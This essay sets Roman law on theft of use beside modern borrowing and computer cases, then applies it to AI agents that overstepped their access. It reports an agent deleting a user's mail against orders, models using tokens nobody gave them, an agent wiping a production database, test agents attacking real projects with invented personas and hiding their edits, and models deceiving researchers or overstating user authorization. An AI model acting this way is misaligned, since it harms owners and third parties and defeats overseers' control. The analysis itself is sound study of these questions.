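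Ulpian's remark that the belief may be true or false does not contradict Sabinus, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. But Pomponius clearly did not require the belief to be reasonable. At Digest 47.2.77 pr., he clears the mistaken borrower of theft and then asks whether the lender can still sue him on the loan. He answers that this depends on how far the borrower was to blame, that is, on whether he had reason to think the owner would not have allowed the use. The question would be pointless if an unreasonable belief had already made him a thief. Pomponius therefore does not treat an honest borrower as a thief, even if his belief was unreasonable, but the borrower may still be liable on the loan. Parenti considers this fragment very important for theft of use.

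The rider's belief could make a large difference to what he owed. If a horse worth 1,000 sesterces dies in an accident on the road beyond Aricia, a rider who reasonably believed that the owner would agree owes nothing, since the owner bears the risk of accidents on a proper loan. A rider whose belief was honest but foolish owes 1,000 on the loan, because he was at fault in being on that road at all. On the assumptions of the earlier table, a rider who knew the owner would object, and was not caught in the act, owes 3,000. If the horse comes home in good condition, the rider who knew the owner would object still owes 2,000, while the foolish one probably owes nothing.

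The exception favoured depositaries even more than borrowers. Pomponius adds that a depositary with the same mistaken belief is never liable on the contract of deposit. Gaius explains that a borrower must keep the thing safe because he benefits from using it, whereas a depositary answers only for fraud. The exception therefore does reward carelessness in a depositary, since a man who agrees to look after his neighbour's cart and uses it, foolishly believing the neighbour would be pleased, owes nothing for having used it.

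The rule protects only a borrower who actually believed the owner would agree, not one who merely claims to have believed it. Neither Gaius nor Ulpian explains who had to prove the belief, but some of the cases contain facts that would have made it hard to credit. The man who borrowed silver for a dinner with friends and took it to the country had given a false reason, which suggests that he expected the owner to refuse the real one. Secrecy would suggest the same. A judge would also have found a belief less credible the more foolish it was, so reasonableness still mattered as evidence, even if the jurists did not require it.

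Later emperors stopped accepting this kind of excuse from people who used force. Under the older law, as Justinian describes it in *Institutes* 4.2.1, a man was not liable for robbery if he forcibly took a thing he wrongly thought was his own and did not know that even owners may not do this. On principle he was not liable for theft either. The emperors feared that robbers would use such claims to escape liability, so they made the man's belief irrelevant, whether or not his mistake was reasonable. If the thing turned out to be his, he lost it, and if it was not, he had to return it and pay its value as well.

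Justinian kept both this severe rule and the borrower's exception in the same book. The difference is defensible because someone who seizes property by force endangers the peace whatever he believes, while a borrower already holds the thing with the owner's consent, and the owner can sue on the loan if the borrower's foolishness causes a loss. A conviction for theft also brought *infamia*, a disgrace that damaged a person's legal standing, which is a heavy consequence for misjudging a friend. Macer, a jurist of the early third century, notes that not even a provincial governor could spare a convicted thief from it (Digest 47.2.64). But the exception leaves a lender with no effective remedy when a borrower rides his horse against his wishes, in the honest but foolish belief that he would agree, and returns it unharmed.

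### Children and the understanding of wrong

A child could know that the owner objected and still not be a thief. Gaius reports at 3.208 that the jurists had debated whether anyone below puberty can steal. Most agreed that, because theft depends on intention, a child is liable only if he is close to puberty and so understands that he is doing wrong. Justinian gives the same answer. Julian, whom Ulpian cites at Digest 47.2.23, asked only whether the child was capable of guilt and did not mention closeness to puberty. On Julian's test a precocious younger child might be liable, though the two tests would usually have led to the same result.

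The Twelve Tables had reduced the punishment for young thieves because of their age, not because of what they understood. According to Gellius, the code provided that boys under age who were caught stealing should be flogged at the praetor's discretion and should make good the damage. A grown man faced a much harsher punishment.

The later rule for children and the exception for borrowers both rest on the principle that theft requires an unlawful intention, but they excuse different kinds of ignorance. The mistaken borrower understands what theft is but misjudges the owner's wishes. A small boy who takes a neighbour's pears after being told to leave them alone knows that the owner objects, but may not understand that taking them is a wrong he has to answer for. To be a thief in Roman law, a person therefore had to know that the owner was unwilling and be able to understand that this made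 the taking wrong.

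## Use without taking: the office computer and the police database

Ulpian holds in Justinian's Digest that nobody can commit theft by words or by writing, because theft requires handling (47.2.52.19, or 53.19 in Scott's numbering). The man on the borrowed horse handles it, but an agent working in a mailbox only produces text. If a tool call is only writing in Ulpian's sense, an agent could delete an entire mailbox against its principal's wishes without committing theft under Roman law.

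The rule mainly helped people who had lied or given bad advice. A man who falsely denies that his neighbour left something with him for safekeeping is not yet a thief, but he becomes one if he hides the thing in order to keep it (47.2.1.2). Someone who persuades another man's slave to run away is not a thief either, and Ulpian compares this to persuading the slave to throw himself off a height. But the persuader is liable for theft if he did it so that a third person could steal the runaway (47.2.36 pr.).

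Most jurists also held that nobody could steal land (47.2.25 pr.). One person could drive another off a field, but the field stayed where it was. A thief could steal trees, stones, sand and fruit from it, because he could carry them away. Like a field, a mailbox stays where it is, on the platform's computers, whatever the agent does. The agent can at most remove the messages in it.

### Whether a tool call can count as handling

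The best argument that use without taking cannot be theft comes from a case about copying. Ulpian considers a man who persuades another's slave to copy the owner's registers (47.2.52.24). The owner can sue him for corrupting the slave, or for fraud if the man makes the copy himself. Ulpian mentions no action for theft in either situation, although copying a register normally involves picking it up. The owner still has his registers and has lost only their secrecy. If a thief carries off account books, however, Ulpian allows the action for theft and counts the sums recorded in them towards the penalty (47.2.27 pr.). An agent that reads messages outside its task is in the copyist's position, so a Roman jurist would probably have told the principal to bring an action other than theft.

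The opposing argument starts from the second half of Ulpian's rule, which makes help or advice punishable once someone handles the thing afterwards. Words can therefore make a person liable through their effects. A man who knocks coins out of someone's hand so that an accomplice can carry them off is liable for theft (47.2.52.13). So is a man who waves a red cloth at cattle to drive them towards thieves, even if he never touches an animal (47.2.50.4). In both cases, however, a human thief completes the theft. When an agent sends a request to delete a message, a mail server, which is not an accomplice, carries it out.

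Another of Ulpian's cases comes closer. Someone persuades a slave to erase his own name from a document such as a bill of sale, and Ulpian agrees with an earlier jurist, Mela, that the owner can sue for theft (47.2.52.23). The persuader only talks, and the victim's own slave changes the document. A mail server does much the same when it deletes Emily's messages at her agent's request. The parallel is incomplete because a stored email can't be picked up, as the slave's document could.

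If data counts as a thing, a tool call that alters or destroys it should probably count as handling it. The erasure case supports this, and the opposite rule would excuse almost any act that a person performs through a machine. But the copying case is still an obstacle to treating mere reading as theft. On this view, Emily's agent handled the threads it archived and the emails it deleted, but an agent that only read about her colleague's salary would have handled nothing. This distinction is awkward because most people would rather lose a few promotional emails than have an agent go through their private ones.

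### The donkey and the milder action

The man who bred from another's donkey gained foals, and Ulpian mentions no harm to the donkey (47.2.52.20). Unless he meant to steal, he faced only the milder action *in factum*, which the praetor allowed on the particular facts when no standard action fitted.

Ulpian does not explain what he means by an intent to steal. He can hardly mean an intent to keep the donkey, because then nobody could commit theft of use. He may mean that the man knew the owner would object, which would put the donkey under the same rule as the borrowed horse. Or he may require something more dishonest, such as a plan to cheat the owner of a stud fee. On either reading, the milder action gave the owner a remedy against someone who was not a thief but had profited from his property. Labeo recommended the same kind of action against a man who frightened cattle with a red cloth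 as a joke.

Many modern legal systems limit theft to cases where someone intends the owner to lose the thing permanently, and treat some kinds of temporary use as separate, usually lighter offences.

### Borrowed cars

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating another's property with the intention of permanently depriving the owner of it. A borrower who intends to return the property therefore does not normally commit theft. The exception is borrowing that amounts to an outright taking, such as keeping a season ticket until the owner has lost most of its benefit.

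Cars did not fit this definition well, because a person who takes one for an evening's drive usually abandons it where someone will find it. Israel had adopted the English definition of stealing, and prosecutors there used to charge such drivers with trespass and stealing the petrol, according to *The Theft of Use and the Element of "Intention to Deprive Permanently"* (1968). Israel passed a special law on vehicles in 1964.

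England has a separate offence of taking a conveyance without the owner's consent, with a maximum prison term of six months, compared with seven years for theft. A driver who believed the owner would have consented has a defence, much as a Roman borrower did, and once he raises it the prosecution must disprove it. An English court held in 1979 that a horse, even with a halter on, is not a conveyance, so the man who rode past Aricia would probably not be committing a crime in England today.

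The word "taking" caused a problem that the Roman jurists had avoided by speaking of handling. Commercial Motor's *When day is done* describes a 1952 case in which a driver used his employer's vehicle for an unauthorised journey during his working day. The court held that he had committed no offence, because he could not take what he already had. Later courts avoided this result. In *R v Phipps* (1970), the Court of Appeal held that people who have permission to use a car for one purpose, and go on using it after that purpose is complete, have taken it without consent unless they reasonably believe that the owner would agree.

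*McKnight v Davies* (1974) extended this to an employed driver who used his employer's lorry for his own ends. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that a brief detour from the proper route need not be a taking. The test was whether the driver had used the lorry in a way that rejected the owner's rights and showed that he had assumed control of it for his own purposes. This test allows for small lapses, but nothing in the surviving reports of Brutus's two cases suggests that he allowed for them.

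South African law descends partly from Roman law by way of Dutch writers, so its courts had to decide whether theft of use was still a crime. In *R v Sibiya* (1955), the country's appeal court held that a person who takes another's thing and uses it temporarily commits no crime. Zulman (2000), in *Die Staat en Leonard Andrè Rheeder*, explains that the court relied on the old writers and on long-established court practice. In 1956, Parliament reversed the result with a statute that punishes anyone who removes a thing from the owner's control in order to use it, even if he means to bring it back. He is not guilty if he had reasonable grounds to think that the owner would have agreed. This is stricter than Pomponius's rule, under which an honest but foolish borrower was no thief.

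The new statute was hard to apply to people who already had the thing in their possession, because several courts held that such a person removes nothing from anyone's control. Rheeder, the defendant in Zulman's case, was a police captain who ran a unit that seized stolen cars and stored them as evidence. With his approval, a sergeant used two of the seized pickups to move house, and another officer used a seized car at a wedding. Rheeder and some colleagues drove a Mercedes to the Kruger game reserve, and he used another car privately for about six months. A provincial court overturned his convictions on the ground that the cars were already in his control.

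Zulman restored the convictions. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that nobody who leaves a car at a garage for a tyre change expects the mechanic to "borrow" it for a trip to Victoria Falls. Zulman reasoned that a mechanic controls the car only as far as the repair requires, and that any unauthorised use beyond that is an offence. Rheeder had access to the keys, so *P*, the set of things he was able to do, included using every car in the yard. But Zulman measured Rheeder's control by *S*, the uses his superiors had agreed to.

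### The city's computer

The owner of a car can't use it while somebody else is driving it, but the owner of a shared computer may not notice any difference when somebody uses it without permission. American courts had to decide in the 1970s and 1980s whether such use could be theft.

Michael McGraw was a computer operator for the city of Indianapolis, which leased computer services for a flat fee and gave him a terminal and some storage of his own. He used a small part of that storage to keep records for his private sales business. The city eventually fired him for unsatisfactory work and for pursuing his business during office hours. He then asked a former colleague to print out his records and erase them, but the printout went to his old supervisor and became the basis of a prosecution. A jury convicted him on two of nine counts of theft.

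Indiana defined theft more broadly than England, since it required only an intent to deprive the owner of "any part of its value or use". The state's Supreme Court nevertheless cleared McGraw by four votes to one. Writing for the majority in *State v. McGraw*, Prentice (1985) asked, "Who was deprived of what?" The computer served all its terminals at once and had never reached its capacity. McGraw's storage was reusable, and the fee the city paid did not depend on how much anyone used. Prentice saw no difference between McGraw's conduct and a mechanic's private use of his employer's hammer. At most, McGraw had committed criminal conversion, a misdemeanour that requires unauthorized control of another's property but no intent to deprive.

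Justice Pivarnik dissented, arguing that time and use are central to a computer system's value, and that the time at McGraw's terminal belonged to the city whether or not anyone else wanted it. This is hard to accept as a reading of the statute, because McGraw could hardly have intended to deprive the city of a use it never lost.

Pivarnik's position is much closer to Roman law. Paul's definition of theft concerns what the user gains, whereas the Indiana statute concerned what the owner loses, and Prentice set McGraw's profit aside as a windfall that had "harmed nobody". A Roman judge would not have needed to find a loss. McGraw had used the city's equipment for gain, and its staff handbook prohibited unauthorized use of city property.

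McGraw might still have escaped liability in Rome, because a borrower who honestly believed that the owner would not mind was not a thief. Other employees sometimes used the computer for their own convenience or amusement. His supervisor knew or suspected that he kept business records on it, and reprimanded him for selling things at work but never for the records. Paul held that putting up with a theft is not the same as agreeing to it, so the supervisor's silence did not amount to consent. But it gave McGraw some reason to think that the city would not mind.

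Indiana prosecutors can now charge computer trespass as a separate offence. In *West v. State*, Kirsch (2021) upheld a trial judge's refusal to dismiss such a charge, which prosecutors had brought alongside a charge of conversion, a misdemeanour of the same class.

### The student with a key in his sock

Eight years before McGraw's case, Virginia's highest court cleared a computer user who looked much guiltier. Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed the university's computer for his dissertation. His adviser neglected to arrange access, and Lund ran his work on other people's accounts.

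To use the machine, Lund handed in a deck of cards with an account number and the number of a locked box, where the centre usually returned the printouts. The centre would not run a deck without both numbers. It carried out the instructions on his cards because the codes were valid, much as a system carries out a tool call that an agent sends with a credential. An investigator recovered from him seven keys to other people's boxes, including one he had hidden in his sock. The centre's director put the unauthorized spending from those accounts at $5,065, and estimated from the cards and printouts that Lund might have used as much as $26,384.16 of computer time.

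The trial court found Lund guilty of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, but the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the conviction. Anson (1977), in *Lund v. Commonwealth*, explained that larceny means taking and carrying away goods, and nobody can carry away time or services. The printouts were physical objects, but the director had valued them as scrap paper. Anson's objection resembles Ulpian's rule on words and writing but goes further, because a Roman thief only had to handle the thing, not carry it away.

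Lund was closer to someone using a stolen credential than to a borrower, since the university had never given him the use of those accounts. Four faculty members testified that he would have received computer time, or probably would have, if he had gone through the proper channels. A Roman jurist would have counted this in his favor only if Lund had believed it when he used the computer. Lund testified that he did not think he was doing anything wrong, but he had initially denied using the computer, and the key in his sock suggests that he expected objections.

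Virginia's legislature reacted quickly. It made computer time and services property in 1978 and passed a much broader Computer Crimes Act in 1984, according to Virginia CLE's *Virginia Business Torts* (2019), a handbook for lawyers. The legislature also made obtaining services such as electricity by fraud a crime, and a later case under that law bears on how to value use.

*Eckle Gladey Penley, Jr. v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Annunziata, 2008) held that only the value of the stolen electricity counted toward the $200 threshold for a felony. The defendant had kept drawing electricity through an illegal meter after the power company cut him off. He took $82.29 worth, but the trial judge added the cost of investigating and disconnecting him, which brought the total above $200. On the same approach, a Roman judge would set the penalty at double the value of the extra ride, not of the horse.

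### The police database

In 2015, police sergeant Nathan Van Buren asked an acquaintance for a loan. The acquaintance was an FBI informant and, the Washington Free Beacon reported, worked with the bureau to set a trap. He offered Van Buren $5,000 to look up the licence plate of a woman from a local strip club. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his official credentials, although department policy did not allow searches for that purpose. A federal court convicted him of a felony and sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

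The charge came under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The act punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that the case depended on the act's definition of "exceeds authorized access". A person does this by using authorized access to a computer to obtain or alter information that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

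Both sides agreed that Van Buren was authorized to use the database, but they disagreed about the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government read it as covering the circumstances of the search. On that reading, Van Buren was not entitled "so" to obtain the record because he was not entitled to look up a plate for money. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for a majority of six in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), rejected that reading. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that she took "so" to refer only to the means of obtaining the information, which was the access Van Buren already had. He was entitled to obtain licence-plate records through that database, including this one.

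Barrett called her test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it such as a file, folder or database. Someone who obtains information from an off-limits area exceeds his authorized access. Barrett wrote, in a passage Mann quotes, that the provision does not cover people who "have improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them". Van Buren's search was in *P*, because his credentials allowed it, but not in *S*, because his department had agreed only to searches for police work. On Barrett's reading, a search does not become a federal crime merely because its purpose takes it outside *S*.

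Barrett also made a practical argument. Many employers forbid personal use of office computers, and if every breach of such a policy were a crime, she wrote, then "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". The ABA Journal reports that she also noted a warning from outside groups that the government's reading would cover people who embellish an online-dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook. The government answered that its charging policy and other parts of the act would prevent such prosecutions, but the majority was not persuaded.

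Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* describes Barrett's further objection that the government's reading would make guilt depend on an employer's choice of words. An employer can tell staff not to *use* the database for private purposes, or not to *access* it for private purposes. Few employees would notice the difference, yet breaking only one of these rules might be a crime.

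Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. He relied on property law, which has long punished people who exceed an owner's consent to use a thing. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, Thomas wrote, but "he cannot take it for a joyride". He thought the act applied the same principle to computers and information.

A Roman jurist would have recognised Thomas's valet as a case like the fuller who wears a customer's clothes, or the depositary who uses what he agreed only to look after. Under the Roman rule, Van Buren would therefore probably have lost on the question of purpose. The database belonged to someone else, he knew that his department allowed searches only for police work, and he expected $5,000 for the search. His working password would not have been a defence, just as a borrower who rode a horse further than agreed could not defend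 himself by saying that the horse went where he directed it.

A Roman plaintiff might still have had trouble showing that Van Buren handled the record, since he only read it. Ulpian gave the owner of copied registers an action for fraud rather than theft. The plaintiff would have been safer accusing Van Buren of misusing the patrol-car terminal, which he certainly handled, than of stealing the record.

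Barrett's worry about ordinary users also applies to the Roman rule, but with less force. Most people who break a website's terms have never read them, and under the Roman rule a person who does not know that the owner objects is not a thief. The Roman action also belonged to the owner, so an employer who didn't care whether his staff read the news at work would not sue. Under the American act, the government decides whether to prosecute. These differences partly justify different answers about purpose. Some of the worry remains, because a clerk who reads the news on an office computer, knowing that his employer would refuse permission, is a thief of use on Gaius's definition. Labeo thought the old judgments about a working animal were harsh, and he would presumably have thought the same here.

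The Court did not settle what counts as a gate, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged that only technical barriers should count. If a written rule can close a gate, an employer could put a folder off-limits just by telling staff not to open it.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court could have taken this further in a dispute over a shopping agent, but it decided the case on the ground that the user, not the agent's provider, was accessing the shop's computers. Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that a platform does not close a gate when it blocks only a customer's choice of software, because the customer's login still works. A platform could reply that its block is a technical barrier, which is what Kerr thought a gate should be.

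The answer matters a great deal for an agent with a broad credential. Emily's mailbox credential allowed deletion, so under a purely technical test her agent passed no closed gate when it deleted her messages. If she had told the agent in writing never to delete anything, the credential would still have worked, and only a court that accepts written rules as gates could find that the agent had passed a closed one.

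## Agents that misused access they were given, and one that used access it was not

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent almost the same task that Emily gives hers. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that can manage its user's email and calendar. Yue asked it to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog.

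OpenClaw began clearing the inbox without waiting. Yue's screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. It kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down every process there.

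Accounts of the damage differ. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, as saying the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. In a later message to Yue, the agent mentioned hundreds of emails, some trashed and some archived.

The cause was the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the summary left out her instruction to wait for approval. The model then generated its next commands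 from text that evidently still included the task but not that instruction.

Three of the five questions have fairly easy answers here. The mailbox was Yue's. Archiving and trashing change stored messages, so they probably count as handling, by analogy with Ulpian's slave who erased his own name from a document. The use was plainly against her will, since she had ruled it out in writing, which a Roman lender did not need to do. Her calling the episode a "rookie mistake" doesn't change this, because trusting someone too much is not consenting to what he does, just as a lender who hands his horse to a reckless friend for a ride to Aricia has agreed only to that ride.

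### What an agent can know

Gaius holds that a borrower is a thief only if he knows he is going against the owner's will. A language model remembers a conversation only through the text it receives each time it generates something, so the simplest test of whether it knew a limit is whether the limit was in that text when it generated the tool call. By this test, OpenClaw did not know Yue's rule when it started deleting, so its first deletions were not theft.

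The agent's own software discarded the rule, so this conclusion may seem too lenient. OpenClaw's documentation warns that compaction summarises older conversation, and users had complained of losing days of material to it. A borrower who tears up his note of the agreed terms and then breaks them deserves some blame, but for Pomponius that kind of blame could make him liable on the loan without making him a thief. Masurius Sabinus, who asked only whether a man had reason to know that the owner was unwilling, might have been stricter. Even so, nothing in the text the model still had pointed to Yue's rule. OpenClaw's developers and, to a lesser extent, Yue had reason to expect its loss.

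The test may also be too strict in the other direction, since a model can overlook a sentence in a very long text. A person who has read the terms of a loan still knows them while thinking about something else, and perhaps the same should hold for a model. Engineers can investigate this in a way no Roman judge could, by running the model many times on the same text, with and without the sentence, and counting how often it deletes anything. If the sentence makes the model wait nearly every time, its absence probably explains the deletions. If the model deletes just as often with the sentence there, the rule had no effect, and it is doubtful that having the rule in the text counts as "knowing" it.

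From 6:01 onwards, Yue sent three messages about a minute apart telling the agent to stop. Whatever had happened to her original instruction, the verdict on the later deletions depends on whether these messages reached the model before it generated the commands. Agent software can hold a new message back until the current series of tool calls has finished. If that happened here, OpenClaw was like a rider already out of earshot when the owner called him back. If the messages did reach the model, the later deletions meet the Roman requirement of knowledge much better than the earlier ones, because the model had received the owner's instruction to stop. The screenshots show that Yue sent the messages and that the commands continued, which is consistent with either explanation.

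### The agent's admission

After stopping the agent, Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied. It added that it had been wrong to trash and archive the emails without showing her a plan or getting her approval.

This reply would be close to conclusive from a human borrower, but it is very weak evidence from OpenClaw. Yue's question put the rule back in the model's context, so the model would probably have agreed with her whether or not the rule had been there an hour earlier. The reply does mention a plan, which her question did not, but an apology for acting without approval could easily mention one. The reply also conflicts with Yue's explanation that compaction had lost the instruction. Her explanation is better because it accounts for why the routine worked on the small inbox and failed on the large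 one.

An admission would be stronger evidence if it included a checkable detail that was not already in the question. A record of the exact text the model was working from when it issued the first deletion would be better still, because a judge would then not need the agent's testimony.

Another reason for caution about apologies from software is that a fluent confession can make an audit seem unnecessary, since somebody appears to have owned up already. Crawford used the term "accountability laundering" for when companies blame the algorithm for a failure. She wants an audit of the whole process instead, to establish what went wrong and who is responsible.

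The apology also does not settle whether the agent could understand that it had done wrong, which the jurists required of a child. A small boy can learn to say sorry for taking the pears before he understands why that was wrong. Most jurists judged a child's understanding by how close he was to puberty, but there is no comparable rule of thumb for a model. The apology did lead OpenClaw to write itself a lasting rule to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. If the software supplies that rule to the model in every later session, another mass deletion could not be put down to forgetting it.

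### The misplaced token

Yue had given OpenClaw access to her mailbox, but Claude Opus 4.6 went further and used a credential that nobody had given it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which describes the company's tests of it, reports one such incident from trials by Anthropic staff. Someone asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, but the model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found an access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

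In this case, the token's owner had agreed to nothing, and the user who wanted the code change could not consent on the owner's behalf. The model resembles a man who takes a horse from a stranger's stable, rather than one who rides a borrowed horse too far. Roman lawyers would have called both men thieves, but only the borrower's case requires working out what was agreed. The model's case is also close to that of Charles Lund, the Virginia student who ran his work on other people's computer accounts.

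The knowledge question is also easier, because Opus 4.6 had not lost an instruction. If Anthropic is right about what the model was aware of, the one fact that mattered was available to it when it acted. The card does not give the evidence for that awareness, though the model's written reasoning would be the obvious place to look. Such reasoning is better evidence than an apology because the model writes it before acting, without an angry user prompting it.

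In another incident, the token belonged to the model's own user. Opus 4.6 needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask an automated assistant a question in a public channel under the user's name. Anthropic notes that someone had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer. This case is much more like the borrowed horse. The permission, *P*, clearly included the token, and the doubt is about *S*, what the user had agreed to. The broad permissions give some support for believing the user would not mind, but letting someone use a computer is rather different from letting them speak publicly in your name.

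Anthropic's clearest example of notice involves an internal tool. To use one of its features in an unsupported way, the model had to set a variable whose name included a warning not to use it for something else "or you will be fired". Setting the variable required the model to write out that warning. The name conveyed what the tool's owners wanted, even though the threat of dismissal does not apply to a language model.

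These were a few cases among hundreds of staff observations. Anthropic also used another model to monitor about a tenth of Opus 4.6's actions in its coding tool and found occasional incidents of the same kinds. The company judged Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy overall as its predecessor.

### The token for another purpose

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database its customers relied on, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent*. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that stored the data.

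The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data and the recent backups. The agent deleted the volume with a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains and had not realised that it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway later helped to recover the data.

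The token belonged to PocketOS, the agent's principal, but PocketOS had not lent it for this task. The agent's nearest Roman counterpart is probably the depositary, who may not use the thing deposited at all. Crane did not know what the token could do, but that ignorance does not count as consent.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises skepticism about the details because some of them come from the chatbot itself. That is sensible, but the list of rules is easier to check than OpenClaw's statement that it remembered, because anyone with the agent's instructions can see whether those rules were in them.

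Even if they were, the agent may have been mistaken about the facts. It was working on the test copy, and if it thought the volume was part of that copy, it had the rules but misidentified the volume. A Roman who took goods he wrongly believed abandoned was not a thief, and the same reasoning would help excuse an agent that destroyed live data it believed was a disposable copy. It would do less to excuse using the token, because the agent had to go looking for it.

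### The open internet connection

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it set agents based on seven models to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

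In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told them to avoid using the connection for anything else, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. The only limit was therefore the purpose for which access was given, as it was for the fuller whose customer never mentioned wearing the clothes. A Roman jurist would easily have found that AISI did not agree to an attack on strangers.

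It is much harder to decide whether the agents knew this. AISI cannot yet say when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed everything was part of a fictional test. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and such concealment would normally count against a borrower. But the task was a simulated attack, and a player in a war game hides from the other side without thinking he is wronging anyone. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its secrecy would not show that it expected a real person to object.

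AISI also found that it had misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by exceeding the intended scope. A borrower in that position might argue that a lender who asks for the impossible must be willing to relax the terms. The agent could have honestly believed this in those runs, but that doesn't explain other runs in which it behaved the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

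### Models from September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were still reporting such behaviour in newer models in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and the first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

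Failing to check back matters more for an agent than it did for a Roman rider. A rider already past Aricia could not easily ask the horse's owner about going farther, so he had to rely on what he believed the owner would say. An agent can usually ask by sending one message. If it can ask and does not, its belief that its principal would agree looks less like an honest guess and more like a way to avoid a refusal. Deceiving the principal about the extra actions would strengthen that suspicion, since nobody needs to deceive someone they think would approve.

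In its September system card for another model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. The company's monitoring still caught it working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. An overstatement could be an honest misreading of the user's request, like the mistake of the borrower who misjudged his friend. Or the model could be closer to the man who borrowed silver for a dinner party and took it to the country, having given a reason he knew to be false. The model's words may be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would again require looking at the text it had and the reasoning it wrote before it acted.

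### Whether an agent can act for gain

These agents fit the Roman rule worst on the question of gain. OpenClaw owned nothing before or after it cleared Yue's inbox. Gaius counted even very slight benefits as gain, including the gratitude a borrower receives for passing the borrowed thing on to a friend, but this still requires someone who can receive the gratitude.

The best candidate for a benefit to the model itself is the score it receives in training. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that behaviour with high scores becomes more likely, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn high scores without doing the job properly. But developers use the score to change the model, and there is little reason to think that the model benefits from it as a rider benefits from a longer ride. An agent working in someone's mailbox does not normally receive a score. It may still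 behave as its training made it likely to behave, but this is more like acting from habit than making a gain.

According to AISI, its agents acted as they did to complete their task. Calling that the agent's gain stretches the word too far, because everyone who acts on purpose is trying to complete something. The man in Paul's example who broke down a door to do an injury also had a purpose, and Paul did not think him a thief.

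Sometimes the principal gains instead, as the user who asked Opus 4.6 for a code change would have gained from its use of a colleague's token. The provider may gain too, because an agent that finishes its tasks attracts customers. This is close to Gaius's point about being generous with other people's property. But neither the user nor Anthropic, the provider, chose to use the token, and if anything was aware that it belonged to someone else, it was the model. The Roman jurists framed their questions on the assumption that the person who knows is also the person who gains, or at least gets something out of it.

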